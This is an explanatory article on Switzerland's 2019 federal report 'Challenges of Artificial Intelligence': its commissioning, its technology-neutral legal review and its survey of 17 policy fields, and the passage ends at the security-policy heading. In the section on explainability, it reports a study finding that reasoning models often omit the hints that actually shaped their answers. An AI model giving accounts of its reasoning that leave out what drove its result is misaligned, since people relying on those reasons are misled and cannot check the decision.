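# The Swiss Government Report "Challenges of Artificial Intelligence" (2019)

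## How the report was commissioned and written

*Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (*Herausforderungen der künstlichen Intelligenz*) is a 115-page report that a working group of Swiss federal officials submitted to the Federal Council, Switzerland's government, in December 2019. The State Secretariat for Education, Research and Innovation (SERI, or SBFI in German) chaired the group. The group's main finding was that existing Swiss law can in principle deal with artificial intelligence (AI) and needs no fundamental change. However, the group warned that fast technical progress could soon overturn this judgement. It also found that the federal offices had already recognised most of the challenges in their fields and had begun to deal with them.

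### The Swiss institutions involved

The Federal Council has seven members, who govern jointly and each head a department, the Swiss name for a ministry. Within the departments, federal offices and state secretariats draft laws, supervise sectors and run programmes. SERI, for example, belongs to the Department of Economic Affairs, Education and Research, while the Federal Office of Communications (OFCOM) belongs to the Department of the Environment, Transport, Energy and Communications. AI affects courts, roads, hospitals and farms, so it does not fall under any single department. The Federal Council therefore turned to an interdepartmental working group, in which officials from every department worked on one text.

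Switzerland's 26 cantons keep every power that the constitution does not give to the federal government, including power over compulsory schooling. According to SERI's web page *Artificial intelligence in the ERI sector* (education, research and innovation), the cantons are responsible for bringing AI into the curriculum. The working group therefore concentrated on challenges within federal powers, and it named the cantons alongside SERI where it assigned tasks in education.

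When the Federal Council (Bundesrat) "takes note" of a report, it acknowledges the document without adopting the contents as its own policy. In December 2019 it took note of the working group's findings and also issued specific mandates for further work on four matters. It made a similar distinction on 12 December 2025, according to its press release *Bund plant gezielte Massnahmen für den Einsatz von KI in der Bundesverwaltung* (2025), when it took note of a plan for using AI in the administration, approved a change to an ordinance, and left the plan's funding to a decision it expected to take in spring 2026.

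### The mandate of September 2018

The report goes back to a decision of 5 September 2018, when the Federal Council replaced the 2016 edition of "Digital Switzerland", its general strategy for digitalisation, with a new one. The Swiss Federal Council's *New guidelines for digital Switzerland* (2018), a press release issued the next day, lists the AI working group among several new themes for the next two years, along with smart cities, experimental ways of working in the administration and closer talks with the cantons. The Bundesrat's *Strategie «Digitale Schweiz 2025»* (2025), a later edition of the strategy, is binding on the federal administration and serves only as guidance for everyone else.

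The group's primary task was to let the departments exchange knowledge and opinions on AI and to coordinate Switzerland's positions in international bodies. It also had to write the report, which the Federal Council wanted by autumn 2019, or by the end of November according to the OECD's database entry on the group, *Interdepartmental Working Group on AI* (2025). The Federal Council asked for an overview of existing measures related to AI, an assessment, based on existing scientific knowledge, of possible new fields of action, and considerations on the transparent and responsible use of AI.

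The Federal Council had also indicated that its first priority was good general conditions for business and research, so that AI could create economic and social value and strengthen Swiss competitiveness. It also wanted conditions under which algorithmic decision systems are transparent and open to checks, have clear lines of responsibility, and respect Swiss values and laws. It committed Switzerland to monitoring and evaluating the effects of AI on private and working life.

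Some people outside the administration wanted faster action. Two weeks after the decision, Regina Surber and Daniel Stauffacher published an article in the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung*, a Zurich daily, demanding an urgent public debate and regulatory engagement. *Swiss strategy on AI development a positive step forward*, a note by the Zurich Hub for Ethics and Technology (ZHET) that welcomed the eventual outcome, lists the article as background reading.

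### Who sat in the working group

The Department of Economic Affairs, Education and Research set up the group in autumn 2018. Sixteen officials belonged to it. Gregor Haefliger of SERI was the chair, and Christian Busch, also of SERI, managed the project. All seven departments had at least one seat, though the distribution was far from even:

| Department | Members | Where they worked |
|---|---|---|
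| Economic Affairs, Education and Research | 6 | SERI (4), State Secretariat for Economic Affairs, general secretariat |
| Environment, Transport, Energy and Communications | 3 | OFCOM (2), general secretariat |
| Finance | 3 | State Secretariat for International Finance, Customs Administration, general secretariat |
| Foreign Affairs | 1 | the department |
| Home Affairs | 1 | Federal Statistical Office |
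| Justice and Police | 1 | Federal Office of Justice |
| Defence, Civil Protection and Sport | 1 | armasuisse, the procurement office |

The offices for public health, roads, agriculture, energy and the environment had no member in the group, although each was responsible for a topic or part of one. The Federal Chancellery, which is the government's staff office, and the federal data protection commissioner are also missing from the list.

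The group continued for about a year after the report. According to SERI, it drew up the 2020 guidelines for the federal administration, and the Federal Council then dissolved the group.

### Seventeen topics and their offices

The group selected the 17 topics it considered most pressing for the Confederation, including international bodies, the labour market, farming, the courts and intellectual property. The office in charge of each field then took responsibility for the work on that topic. For example, the State Secretariat for Economic Affairs (SECO) covered the labour market, and the Federal Office of Public Health covered health care.

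The amount of consultation varied by field. Where the group thought the offices had already covered AI well enough, it saw little need to do more. For other fields it set up project teams with a broad membership, seven of which were large and interdepartmental. The group also consulted numerous experts and interested parties from science and business.

All 17 texts follow the same four steps. In each, an office explained why AI matters in its field, described the specific challenges with an emphasis on federal powers, listed what the Confederation or others were already doing, and assessed whether these activities were enough. The office only had to say what further steps might be necessary if it found they were not.

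Several of the texts draw on longer papers from 2019, which the report condenses for the government. SERI's website lists five of these papers, on international bodies, education, media and the public, automated mobility, and cybersecurity and security policy. SBFI's *Internationale Gremien und künstliche Intelligenz* (2019), the paper on international bodies, is dated 15 August 2019, and its opening lines appear almost word for word in the report. For education, SERI commissioned a contribution from Pierre Dillenbourg, a professor of learning technologies at EPFL, the federal institute of technology in Lausanne, and based much of the text on it.

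SERI commissioned two further papers from the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW), one on industry and services and the other on science and research. For the second, *Künstliche Intelligenz in Wissenschaft und Forschung* (2019), SATW held structured interviews with seven experts from different disciplines about challenges, current activities and possible needs for action. It then discussed the draft with AI specialists proposed by swissuniversities, the umbrella body of the Swiss universities. SERI finalised the version that went into the report. Both the eight-page paper and the report carry a notice that the text reflects the experts' opinion, which leaves open how far government officials shared it.

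In February 2019, SERI also surveyed Swiss institutions on whether they wanted to take part in the Digital Europe Programme, a funding scheme that the European Union was planning for 2021 to 2027. Of the 150 institutions that answered, 84 were interested in the part on AI, 61 of them public and 23 private. Because these institutions were potential recipients of the money, SERI presented the result as a description of their interests, not as an argument for joining.

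### What this method favours

Dividing the work this way was practical because the officials who wrote about a field knew its statutes and current projects, and would later have to carry out much of what the group recommended. A small central team would have struggled to cover 17 fields in about a year.

The drawback was that each office assessed a field it was already responsible for. In the last of the four steps, it had to decide whether current activities, many of them its own, were sufficient. SECO, for instance, described the labour market monitoring that the Federal Council had ordered in 2017, saw no need for new measures, and promised to keep following developments. SERI chaired the group, managed the project and was the lead office for the European programme, education, and science and research.

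The way the group counted needs for action may also help explain why it found that the administration had most matters in hand, although this does not show that the finding was wrong. The group treated a need as additional only where existing activities and powers could not deal with it. An office that saw a problem in its own field could therefore record it as ongoing work. Problems that fell between offices, or for which nobody had a clear remit, were more likely to reach the government as something new.

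The method also allowed an office to reopen a settled question. In 2017 the Federal Council had concluded that social media needed no additional regulation for the time being. Two years later the project group on media and the public asked for a separate study, led by OFCOM and the Federal Chancellery, of how Switzerland should govern search engines and social networks.

The outside experts, who might have provided a check on the offices, had positions of their own. SATW names 20 experts for its paper on industry and services, including people from ABB, Microsoft, Siemens, Swiss Re, the consultancy PwC and several universities. They thought business itself should deal with the most important challenges of AI in those sectors, and they counted overregulation among the economic risks. No trade union or consumer organisation appears on SATW's lists. The experts also suggested that the Confederation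 formulate a common national vision for AI, and the working group responded by recommending strategic guidelines.

### Delivery and structure

The Federal Council took note of the report on 13 December 2019, a few weeks after the deadline. SERI offers the executive summary in English, and the full text exists in German and French. The French version, *Défis de l'intelligence artificielle* by SEFRI (SERI's French abbreviation), is 120 pages long.

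The report has six chapters, preceded by a ten-page executive summary. Chapter 1 sets out the mandate. Chapter 2 discusses the term "artificial intelligence" and its economic importance, and chapter 3 describes what AI systems can do and where their technical weaknesses lie. Chapter 4 examines these weaknesses from a legal point of view. Chapter 5 compares Swiss research, development and use of AI with those of other countries. Chapter 6 covers the 17 topics and fills 50 of the 115 pages. The annexes contain an overview of the action fields (the tasks that the group assigned to particular offices), an introduction to machine learning and a bibliography.

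### Technology neutrality

All six chapters draw on technology neutrality, the Swiss policy principle that the law should, where possible and sensible, treat comparable activities and risks alike, whatever technology people use. Legislators who follow it write rules about what someone does and what harm may result, rather than about a particular kind of machine.

Under the draft data protection law then before parliament, for example, anyone who lets a computer alone make a decision with legal or other significant effects on a person must inform that person. The duty applies whether the program learned from millions of records or uses a fixed formula, since in both cases no human has examined the decision.

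The working group gave three reasons for this approach. Neutral rules are flexible. They leave competition between technologies to the market, where the Federal Council believes it belongs. They also help with the problem that legislation often lags behind technical progress. By the same reasoning, the Confederation largely refrains from promoting specific technologies in its research and innovation funding.

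Switzerland has made exceptions to the principle of technology neutrality. Motor vehicles, nuclear energy and genetically modified organisms each brought new dangers, and parliament introduced special strict liability rules for each, under which a designated person must pay for damage even without being at fault. Parliament can depart from neutrality when a technology creates a danger that the general rules do not cover well, and the group accepted that this might one day be true of AI.

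It is less clear that the report independently supports technology neutrality. In chapter 4 the group listed it among the principles on which it had based its work, and in the executive summary it wrote that the report confirms the principle's value, particularly in a field that changes as quickly as AI. A review that takes a principle as its premise can confirm it only weakly. The review of the 17 topics did test the principle to some extent, because the offices could have found AI applications that neutral rules do not cover, but they began the review already presuming the principle.

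## How the report defines AI and tests Swiss law against it

Officials who want technology-neutral law need to know what new things people can do with AI and what harm may follow, but they do not need an exact definition of AI. In chapters 2 to 4 of the SBFI report, the working group therefore described AI by its structural features, meaning properties that current systems tend to share. It then matched the problematic features with areas of law and asked whether existing law in each area was adequate.

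### Why the working group did not define AI

Most definitions of AI refer to human intelligence. The 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth research project, which gave the field its name, described machines doing things that would require intelligence in a person. Such a definition helps only if human intelligence can itself be defined, and science has no clear definition of it. The working group also thought the comparison misleads people about what machines can do. Simple chat programs briefly passed as human in the 1960s. In May 2018 Google demonstrated a telephone assistant that booked appointments, with pauses and sounds like "hmm" added to make it seem human.

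The boundaries of AI are also unclear. A thermostat follows a simple rule but still shows a kind of intelligent behaviour. Banks can decide on loans with older statistical methods or with machine learning. People tend to stop calling something AI once machines do it well, as happened with chess computers.

The group drew its structural features from several scientific sources and discussed them with AI experts proposed by swissuniversities. It described the result as a snapshot that might need revision.

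The report also distinguished AI systems from machine learning, the methods by which a computer derives patterns from examples. According to the report, a machine learning algorithm only finds patterns and makes simple predictions. An AI system can solve harder problems because people have divided them into many simple predictions and defined how the components work together. In an automated car, one component reads a speed limit sign, another detects a slower vehicle ahead, and a third estimates how likely a right turn is. Together they make the car drive below the limit.

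### Four capabilities and two weaknesses

The other capabilities depend on learning from complex data. Satellite images existed for decades before computers could analyse them properly. A person recognises a car by its wheels, windows and seats, but a computer receives only pixels and forms its own concept of a car from recurring edges and contours. This makes AI systems dependent on data, which the group called their Achilles heel. Most methods need a lot of data, and image recognition needs pictures that someone has already labelled.

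These systems produce predictions, in the statistical sense of filling in missing information. Given a liver scan, a system might assign a probability of 66.6 percent that a growth is benign, 33.3 percent that it is malignant and 0.1 percent that it does not exist. The doctor must still decide whether to order an invasive examination, weighing the consequences of acting and of not acting in all three cases. Developers can automate this decision too, but the group thought most systems worked better when a person made it.

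AI systems can also imitate human abilities such as recognising faces, translating and composing music, but the group warned that the likeness is superficial. In one experiment, researchers altered a picture of a panda with noise too faint for people to see, and an image classifier's output changed from "panda" with 57.7 percent confidence to "gibbon" with 99.3 percent.

Finally, a system that perceives its surroundings and turns predictions into decisions can act largely autonomously. The group thought this capability had the most far-reaching regulatory consequences, but it did not consider autonomy enough to identify AI, since a toaster with a sensor would then count as AI.

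The two weaknesses are opacity and systematic error. With many of the most successful methods, nobody can explain how the system reached a particular result. It may be true that the result depends nonlinearly on 1,000 inputs, each with its own weight, but saying so would hardly help a user. Opacity mainly affects deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, while some other methods produce classifications that people can follow.

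Systematic error, or bias, arises when estimates deviate from the true value in a consistent direction, for instance because the data over-represent one group. Some image classifiers label a picture "train" whenever they detect rails, which is usually correct even though they have not learned to recognise trains. The group wrote that the effect of such errors grows with sample size. More precisely, additional data reduce random error but not systematic error, so a large dataset can make a wrong result look reliable.

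All of these features also occur outside AI, but the group considered their combination new. A self-driving vehicle, for example, is both hard to understand and open to manipulation.

### From technical problems to legal questions

Chapter 4 opens with a short table that pairs each technical problem with a legal one. The version below adds the main rule the group relied on and an example from its discussion.

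| Technical problem | Legal question | Main rule | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous action | Responsibility and liability | Only a natural or legal person can be liable | A robot causes damage while nobody is supervising it |
| Opacity | Transparency | Duty to inform people about automated individual decisions | A machine alone issues a speeding fine |
| Systematic error | Possible discrimination | Existing bans on discrimination, such as the Gender Equality Act | A lender refuses everyone in a neighbourhood where 80 percent pay late |
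| Availability and quality of data | Data access and data protection | Federal data policy, data protection and copyright law | A developer copies protected texts to train a system |

The pairing turns vague worries about AI into questions that lawyers can answer. Each question is more serious in some applications than in others. For example, a missing explanation harms nobody when a system recommends music, but it affects fundamental rights when a system estimates that a convicted person will reoffend.

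The table leaves out manipulation, the use of AI to steer people's behaviour without their noticing. The working group discussed it only later, in its chapter on media and public opinion. *Künstliche Intelligenz* (Braun Binder, Burri et al., 2021), an article by six Swiss legal scholars, gave manipulation its own section alongside transparency, data protection, discrimination and liability.

### The principles behind the legal test

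The group took its standard of judgement from earlier Federal Council statements on digital technology, and set out seven principles:

- The state creates good general conditions and leaves the choice of technology to individuals and companies.
- Regulators examine applications and their effects, and look there for gaps and for risks to fundamental rights.
- Rules stay technology-neutral, with exceptions where necessary.
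- In the market economy, the state intervenes on grounds of efficiency only if it can improve on the current situation.
- Private parties may in principle use AI, and must obey existing law when they do.
- Lawmakers give effect to fundamental and human rights throughout the legal order.
- Courts and authorities need a sufficient legal basis for their use of AI.

Under these principles, anyone who wants a new rule for private business must show that it is needed. The state should generally not regulate unless there is a market failure or another overriding public interest. The group also wrote that regulation is needed where AI affects fundamental rights or existing law proves inadequate, and that AI can affect practically all fundamental rights. The two statements are compatible if protecting these rights counts as an overriding public interest. Whether a new rule is justified then depends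 on how seriously AI must interfere with them, and the group set no threshold.

### Liability for autonomous machines

Swiss liability law treats a robot as a thing. Liability always attaches to something a person did or failed to do, even if the machine ran unsupervised. The group doubted that machines could act with intent, negligence or fault, or have the capacity of judgement that the law requires. The Federal Council considered the existing rules sufficient because no gaps in responsibility had yet appeared. It took the same view of criminal law, under which prosecutors can treat an offence committed with a robot like one committed with any other object.

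Few highly autonomous machines were in use in 2019, so the absence of known gaps in the law was weak evidence that none existed. If a system does something its user could not have foreseen, the injured person may be unable to show that anybody was careless. *Kopflos klug*, the short version of a 2020 study for TA-SWISS, the Swiss foundation for technology assessment, describes a proposal to borrow from the law on animals. A dog's owner pays for the damage it does unless the owner can prove that they took proper care. Critics of the analogy reply that with AI a person has delegated the task to the machine, so the chain of events begins with that person. The experts TA-SWISS cites clearly rejected, at least for the time being, the more radical idea of giving AI systems legal personality.

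The working group saw strict liability as a possible later remedy for AI. Parliament had already introduced it for cars and nuclear power, on the reasoning that whoever profits from a technology should bear its risks. The group did not say what evidence would show that AI needed strict liability too. *Ein Rechtsrahmen für den Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz (KI) in der Schweiz* (2024), a set of slides from October, lists the Product Liability Act and sector-specific liability rules as needing amendment, and treats the general rule on fault as usable in its present form.

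### Decisions made wholly by machine

For transparency, the group relied mainly on the draft Data Protection Act. The group gave the example of an automated individual decision to issue a speeding fine, based only on photographs of the number plate and driver, an automatic search of the vehicle register and a facial recognition tool. The draft's duty to inform would apply, and the driver could state their position, ask for a human review and learn the logic behind the decision.

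These duties do not apply if a person assesses the case and is free to depart from the machine's result. The constitutional right to be heard also obliges authorities to give reasons in such cases. An authority that relies on AI therefore needs a system that shows which information, criteria and assumptions led to the result.

The main safeguards became law in the revised Data Protection Act, which Parliament passed in September 2020 and which took effect on 1 September 2023. Draft Article 19 became Article 21, which contains the duty to inform people about automated decisions and the right to a human review. It allows exceptions, for example where the person has expressly consented to an automated decision. Federal bodies must label their automated decisions. Article 25 gives people the right to learn that such a decision exists and the logic behind it. Article 22 requires an impact assessment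 before any data processing that is likely to pose a high risk.

In *Wenn Algorithmen für uns entscheiden*, the full TA-SWISS study, Christen, Mader and colleagues (2020) expected the rule on automated decisions to apply relatively rarely, because a person takes part in most practical uses of AI. A credit decision could thus fall outside the rule if a bank employee reads the credit score, even if the employee nearly always follows it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation prohibits wholly automated decisions in principle, with exceptions. Christen and colleagues thought Switzerland was right to require only that people be informed, but they wanted companies that use AI for important decisions to disclose more on request, including to civil society organisations. They proposed stricter duties for the state and suggested a public register of its AI systems.

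### Whether explainability costs performance

In the summary of the SBFI report, the group wrote that making AI systems easier to understand reduces their performance, which might be undesirable in medical diagnosis, for example. It reasoned that developers optimise current systems to find relationships on their own. If greater understandability always reduced performance, every legal demand for an explanation would do so too.

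The claim is too general. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that simple models often perform about as well as complex ones on structured data with meaningful variables, such as a person's age and number of previous convictions. Many decisions on credit and reoffending use this kind of data, so a lender or a court may be able to demand a readable model with little loss of accuracy. The trade-off is much more plausible for images, speech and text, where large neural networks perform best and researchers can only partly explain how they work.

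Some language models write out their reasoning before answering, which often improves their answers, so a readable account and high performance can go together. But the account may be incomplete. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic put hints into test questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. An authority that copied such an account into its decision could give reasons that played no part in the result. Christen and colleagues point out that human decision-makers also often supply their reasons afterwards, and that critics therefore consider some demands on machines unrealistically high.

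### Discrimination between private parties

The working group argued that AI might create new kinds of discrimination, besides repeating old prejudices found in the data. In its example, 80 percent of the residents of a neighbourhood pay their bills late, and a company refuses credit to everyone who lives there, including the 20 percent who pay on time. AI can also use other data to infer information that an employer may not ask for, such as whether an applicant is pregnant.

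The working group drew on the distinction in Swiss law between direct discrimination, where someone decides on the basis of group membership, and indirect discrimination, where an apparently neutral criterion puts a group at a disadvantage. The Gender Equality Act bans discrimination by sex in employment, including when a private employer selects applicants with AI. The working group added that the data protection rules would help, since a person could demand a human review.

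Neither law gives much protection to the reliable payers in the group's example. The Gender Equality Act covers sex discrimination in employment, whereas the company discriminates by address in lending. The other law provides for human review only if the decision was wholly automated, and the reviewer may apply the same rule about the neighbourhood.

Christen and colleagues explain that the Swiss constitution's ban on discrimination has no direct effect between private parties, apart from the right to equal pay. However, authorities must ensure that fundamental rights also take effect between private parties where the rights are suited to this, so parliament may have to act. Christen and colleagues recommended that parliament examine whether discrimination law needed changes. They doubted that data protection law was the right tool, because it regulates how people process personal data and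 largely does not cover the consequences.

Even a broader ban would leave a difficult choice between definitions of equal treatment. The working group noted that it can mean giving members of two groups the same chance of a positive prediction, or making errors equally often in both. The American system COMPAS, which estimates whether offenders will reoffend, shows how such standards can conflict. According to TA-SWISS, it wrongly rated African Americans as high-risk almost twice as often as it did white people, while its maker defended it as equally precise for both groups.

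A calculation shows how both can be true. Take two groups of 1,000 people, one in which 500 will reoffend and one in which 200 will. In each group the system identifies 60 percent of the future reoffenders, and 60 percent of the people it flags do reoffend. In the first group it flags 500 people, 200 of them wrongly, which is 40 percent of those who would not have reoffended. In the second it flags 200 people, 80 of them wrongly, which is 10 percent. As long as the groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect system cannot have the same precision and the same two error rates in both. Someone has to choose which of these measures matters most, and a general ban on discrimination does not settle that choice.

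The Federal Council kept to the group's position in its reply to a parliamentary question from Edith Graf-Litscher, documented in datenrecht.ch's *Interpellation Graf-Litscher (19.4462)*. It stated that existing law in principle also covers discrimination by AI systems, and promised measures if the law proved insufficient. Braun Binder and other legal scholars, however, saw a need for action in Swiss law and wrote their 2021 article as an appeal to the legislator. Discrimination is the only problem for which the 2024 slides list an entirely new law, an equal treatment act, among the needed changes.

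The question was still open when two federal commissions, one for women's issues (EKF) and one against racism (EKR), requested a legal opinion on it. According to their *Empfehlungen Schutz vor algorithmischer Diskriminierung*, the opinion was to examine protection against algorithmic discrimination and identify any need for action. By contrast, *KI in der Schweiz* (2026), a position paper by the Swiss business federation economiesuisse, rejects an AI act, particularly one on the EU model, and accepts only selective and flexible amendments to existing laws.

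The group's position is a better answer to the demand for a special AI law than to the scholars' argument. Rules that apply to every technology also apply to AI, but if no rule forbids a private lender to discriminate by address, a lender that uses AI to do so breaks no rule. A general equal treatment act could also be technology-neutral, so one can accept the group's principles and still reject its conclusion. In chapter 4 the group wrote only that Swiss law could meet these risks to a certain extent. The summary omits this qualification and presents discrimination as a particular example of a problem that existing law covers.

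### Access to data and its protection

The group described a conflict over data but did not resolve it. Developers want open access to data, which the federal data policy encourages, but the data may contain personal information or protected works. By combining personal data from several sources, a company can build a detailed profile of someone without asking them anything. Training a system usually involves copying the material, which in principle infringes copyright if the material is protected. The group acknowledged that this could seriously hinder AI development. Christen and colleagues added that harm can also come from data about things rather than people, which the Data Protection Act does not cover.

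### The verdict and the technology of 2026

The group based its conclusion that Swiss law needed no fundamental change on these four comparisons. Christen and colleagues similarly called a general AI act pointless given the breadth of applications, and recommended rules for specific problems in each field. The two conclusions are not fully independent, since the projects exchanged information and the working group cited the unfinished TA-SWISS manuscript several times.

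The group had warned that fast progress could invalidate its conclusion, and two of its technical assumptions have since proved wrong. It assumed that AI systems were narrow, each built for a particular task, and that the knowledge needed to assemble them would remain hard to automate for the foreseeable future.

By December 2026, a single general-purpose model can translate, interpret images, write software and discuss law or medicine. Working as agents, such models often finish software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more, including much of the assembly work that the group reserved for human experts. They can also handle a test of common sense that the group cited as beyond computers. In the test, councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, or because "they" advocated it, and the reader has to work out who "they" are.

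The group's warning about manipulation has aged better, as people can still mislead current models with specially designed inputs.

These changes make it harder to judge AI purely by its applications. In 2019 the group could identify people who had designed a system for a known purpose, chosen to use it for that purpose and decided how to check its results. The developer of a general model may not know whether a customer will use it to write letters or to screen tenants. The rules on lending or employment still apply to whoever uses the model for those purposes, but liability is harder to assign. A court must find the person whose act or omission caused the damage, who could be the developer, the company that adapted the model or the user who gave the instruction.

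## How the report surveys 17 policy fields and decides where to act

The legal review did not settle whether particular fields, such as the labour market or the media, needed state action. Before examining these fields, the working group compared Swiss AI research and industry with those of other countries. It concluded in chapter 5 of the SBFI report that Switzerland was in a good starting position, which weakened the case for a large public programme.

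### Switzerland's starting position

Researchers in Switzerland published 1,685 papers on AI between 2011 and 2015, against 25,471 from the United States and more than 41,000 from China. However, other researchers cited the Swiss papers unusually often. The group used a measure of citation impact that compares papers with others in the same discipline and sets the average at 1. Switzerland scored 2.71, the highest in the world, ahead of Singapore (2.24), Hong Kong (2.00) and the United States (1.79). China came 34th. Switzerland came 14th in a separate ranking by number of highly cited papers on machine learning.

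Switzerland's patent ranking also depends on whether all patents are counted or only the best ones. Switzerland accounted for 0.4 percent of AI patent applications worldwide and ranked 16th, while Japan, South Korea and the United States together accounted for more than 60 percent. The consultancy EconSight counted only "world-class" patents, meaning the top tenth in each technology by market coverage and citations in other patents. Switzerland ranked third in these patents per head in 2018, behind Israel and the United States.

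These measures reflect research more than the use of AI. A few very successful papers can raise an average citation score, and the publication data ended four years before the report. Multinational companies often file patents from their headquarters, so some "Swiss" patents may reflect work done elsewhere. The group counted start-ups as evidence of use. Switzerland had many per head, but a count of new firms does not show how many existing firms use AI. The experts consulted on industry and services thought AI use there was only beginning and many projects were pilots.

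The group also found weaknesses. Research on processing and storing large amounts of data, and on connecting devices, had grown much more slowly in Switzerland than in the leading countries. Finance, one of the country's largest industries, had a below-average share of Swiss AI patents.

### The 17 fields and the 37 action fields

The group divided its survey into 17 fields and gave each one or more action fields:

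| Field | Action fields | Main tasks |
|---|---|---|
| International bodies | 3 | Coordinate Swiss positions, strengthen global governance, promote Geneva |
| Digital Europe Programme | 1 | Examine Swiss participation |
| Labour market | 1 | Observe the effects of AI |
| Industry and services | 1 | Observe developments |
| Education | 2 | Teach the necessary skills, ensure responsible use |
| Science and research | 1 | Maintain expertise |
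| Cybersecurity and security policy | 4 | Examine new threats, adapt defence plans |
| Media and public opinion | 2 | Study online platforms, follow the use of AI in journalism |
| Automated mobility | 4 | Prepare rules, data exchange and approval of vehicles |
| Health care | 2 | Review rules on research data and the development of medicines |
| Finance | 3 | Follow duties to clients, operational risks and insurance premiums |
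| Agriculture | 1 | Observe developments |
| Energy, climate and environment | 2 | Reduce barriers, open up environmental data |
| Public administration | 4 | Share data and expertise, inform staff, review legal bases |
| General legal framework | 2 | Study international rules, watch how AI systems deal with consumers |
| Courts | 1 | Observe AI that supports decisions |
| Data and intellectual property | 3 | Continue existing work |

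The text on finance shows how an office went from describing its field to deciding whether to act. The Department of Finance first explained that AI was relevant because banks already used it to detect credit card fraud and could automate much more. It then described the challenges. For example, a bank must document its reasons for recommending an investment and make them available to the client, but it may be unable to do so if nobody can explain the algorithm's result. Under existing activities, the department noted that it was following developments and that the financial market supervisor already oversaw banks and insurers. Finally, it concluded that AI required no special change to financial regulation for the time being and that ordinary revisions of the law could address new questions.

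Each action field ends with a short entry that lists the responsible office, the status and whether additional action is needed. The status is usually "observation" or "implementation" within existing powers. Only three of the 37 action fields are marked as needing additional action, and their status is "examination for the Federal Council".

An office could still have work to do after a "no", so the number of new mandates is a poor measure of how much work lay ahead. For the administration, the group wrote that the use of AI would require legal changes in the medium to long term, but it saw no additional need because the offices could prepare these changes themselves. Energy and mobility received only "no" verdicts, yet the text on energy proposes examining an AI strategy for the sector, and the one on mobility calls for additional public resources.

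The group sorted its results into three classes. The first contains tasks for the whole administration: monitoring the technology, exchanging knowledge and coordinating positions abroad, and holding a dialogue with business, science and civil society. The group chose the Plateforme Tripartite for the exchange of knowledge. This forum is open to anyone interested, and OFCOM had created it to prepare for a United Nations summit on the information society. The second class contains the 37 action fields. The third contains the matters for which existing activities and powers were not enough, three of which are also among the 37.

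### The labour market: observation is enough

SECO saw no sign that AI would change the labour market in a fundamentally different way from earlier technologies. It expected machines to take over some tasks and to make people more productive at others, which could raise their wages. Cheaper production would also lower prices, leaving consumers with more to spend and creating demand for workers elsewhere. SECO acknowledged that this last effect was hard to quantify.

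The report relied on OECD estimates that 14 percent of jobs in the organisation's mostly wealthy member countries were at high risk of automation, and that the tasks in a further 32 percent could change markedly over the coming decades. The OECD thought total employment was unlikely to fall. It also did not predict that 14 percent of workers would become unemployed, since people can change jobs and employers may keep them for other tasks. The percentages are averages across countries, so the Swiss figures could be higher or lower.

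SECO added that new technology had not reduced total employment in developed countries, since new jobs had so far always made up for those that disappeared. The Federal Council had expected the same of digitalisation in a 2017 report. SECO forecast gradual rather than disruptive change in the coming years and concluded that AI required no new labour market measures. It would observe developments, while existing education programmes helped workers to adapt.

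The forecast depends heavily on the speed of change. SECO warned that AI could cause unemployment if machines replaced tasks very quickly or workers' skills adapted too slowly. But the arrangements for detecting such a change were slow, as the Federal Council expected the report on its labour market monitoring only after five years, by the end of 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so a report due then could hardly measure the effects of general-purpose language models.

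The text on education counted creativity and problem-solving among the skills that machines could not yet take over. The general-purpose models of 2026 can solve many problems that call for these skills. This weakens the case for expecting only gradual change, but does not show that Swiss employment has fallen. Testing that would require comparing vacancies, wages and unemployment in the occupations most exposed to AI with those in other occupations.

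### Media and public opinion: a gap between existing rules

The project group on media reached a different conclusion, although its evidence of harm was also limited. It was mainly concerned with "intermediaries": search engines, social networks and video platforms that produce little content themselves but use AI to decide what people see.

Swiss newspapers and broadcasters use AI too. The news agency Keystone-SDA had a program called Lena that wrote articles, and the publisher Tamedia had one called Tobi. But these organisations work under known rules. The Swiss Press Council applies the industry's own code of conduct, and broadcasters must also obey the radio and television act. Intermediaries, by contrast, select information by criteria that are neither journalistic nor transparent, and they generally pursue commercial goals.

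The project group listed several ways AI could harm public debate. A platform may repeatedly show people similar content, or delete lawful posts because its software has misjudged them. Political advertisers can send anonymous messages to narrowly chosen groups. Outsiders can use automated accounts to make a minority view look popular or to hide opposing views.

The report did not claim that this was already happening on a large scale. It found no robust evidence of "filter bubbles", and the studies it cited suggested that social media tended to make debate more varied. Economic inequality and distrust of elites probably influenced votes more than false information did. The project group still thought that intermediaries clearly had the potential to use AI for political or commercial ends, or to let others do so.

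SECO also faced an uncertain future risk but decided only to observe. The main difference is that SECO already had a monitoring programme and established labour market policies, whereas basic questions about the legal and social responsibility of intermediaries were unanswered. As more people came to use these platforms, the project group no longer considered the Federal Council's 2017 policy of self-regulation and observation sufficient, so it requested a separate study. For the media's own use of AI, the group considered observation enough.

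This is a reasonable basis for a study, which costs little and may show that no new rules are needed. But the project group identified possible harms without showing how often they occurred, so it would be a weak basis for restricting platforms.

### The administration: expertise in too few places

The federal administration was itself only beginning to use AI. In March 2019 the group knew of seven projects, all of them studies, prototypes or otherwise at an early stage:

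| Office | Projects |
|---|---|
| Federal Statistical Office | Classifying land use from aerial photographs; assigning businesses to economic sectors; finding typical patterns in benefit payments and employment; checking data for errors |
| Customs Administration | Analysing company profiles, risks and smuggling; evaluating a chatbot |
| State Secretariat for Migration | A limited trial that assigns asylum seekers to cantons according to their job prospects |

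The migration project had the most direct consequences for individuals, because it could influence where a person lived. The group wanted humans to keep making the final decisions on a person's legal position or state benefits, at least in the short to medium term. It argued that the error rates of AI systems were partly unknown and that public authorities could tolerate very few errors.

The group argued for a new mandate on organisational grounds. Anyone could buy AI software or download it for free, but adapting it to an office's needs required experts. The administration had such experts in only a few places and found them hard to recruit. Each of its roughly 70 units could start projects within its own powers, but the group thought that separate solutions would waste money and that building up expertise in every unit made little sense. It therefore proposed examining the option of a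 common contact point or competence network to advise all the units.

The network would have an advisory role and a technical focus. The group did not propose that it approve projects or check them for discrimination. An office planning something like the asylum trial could get help building the system, but would still have to judge for itself whether using it was lawful and fair.

### Security policy: many questions, no new mandate

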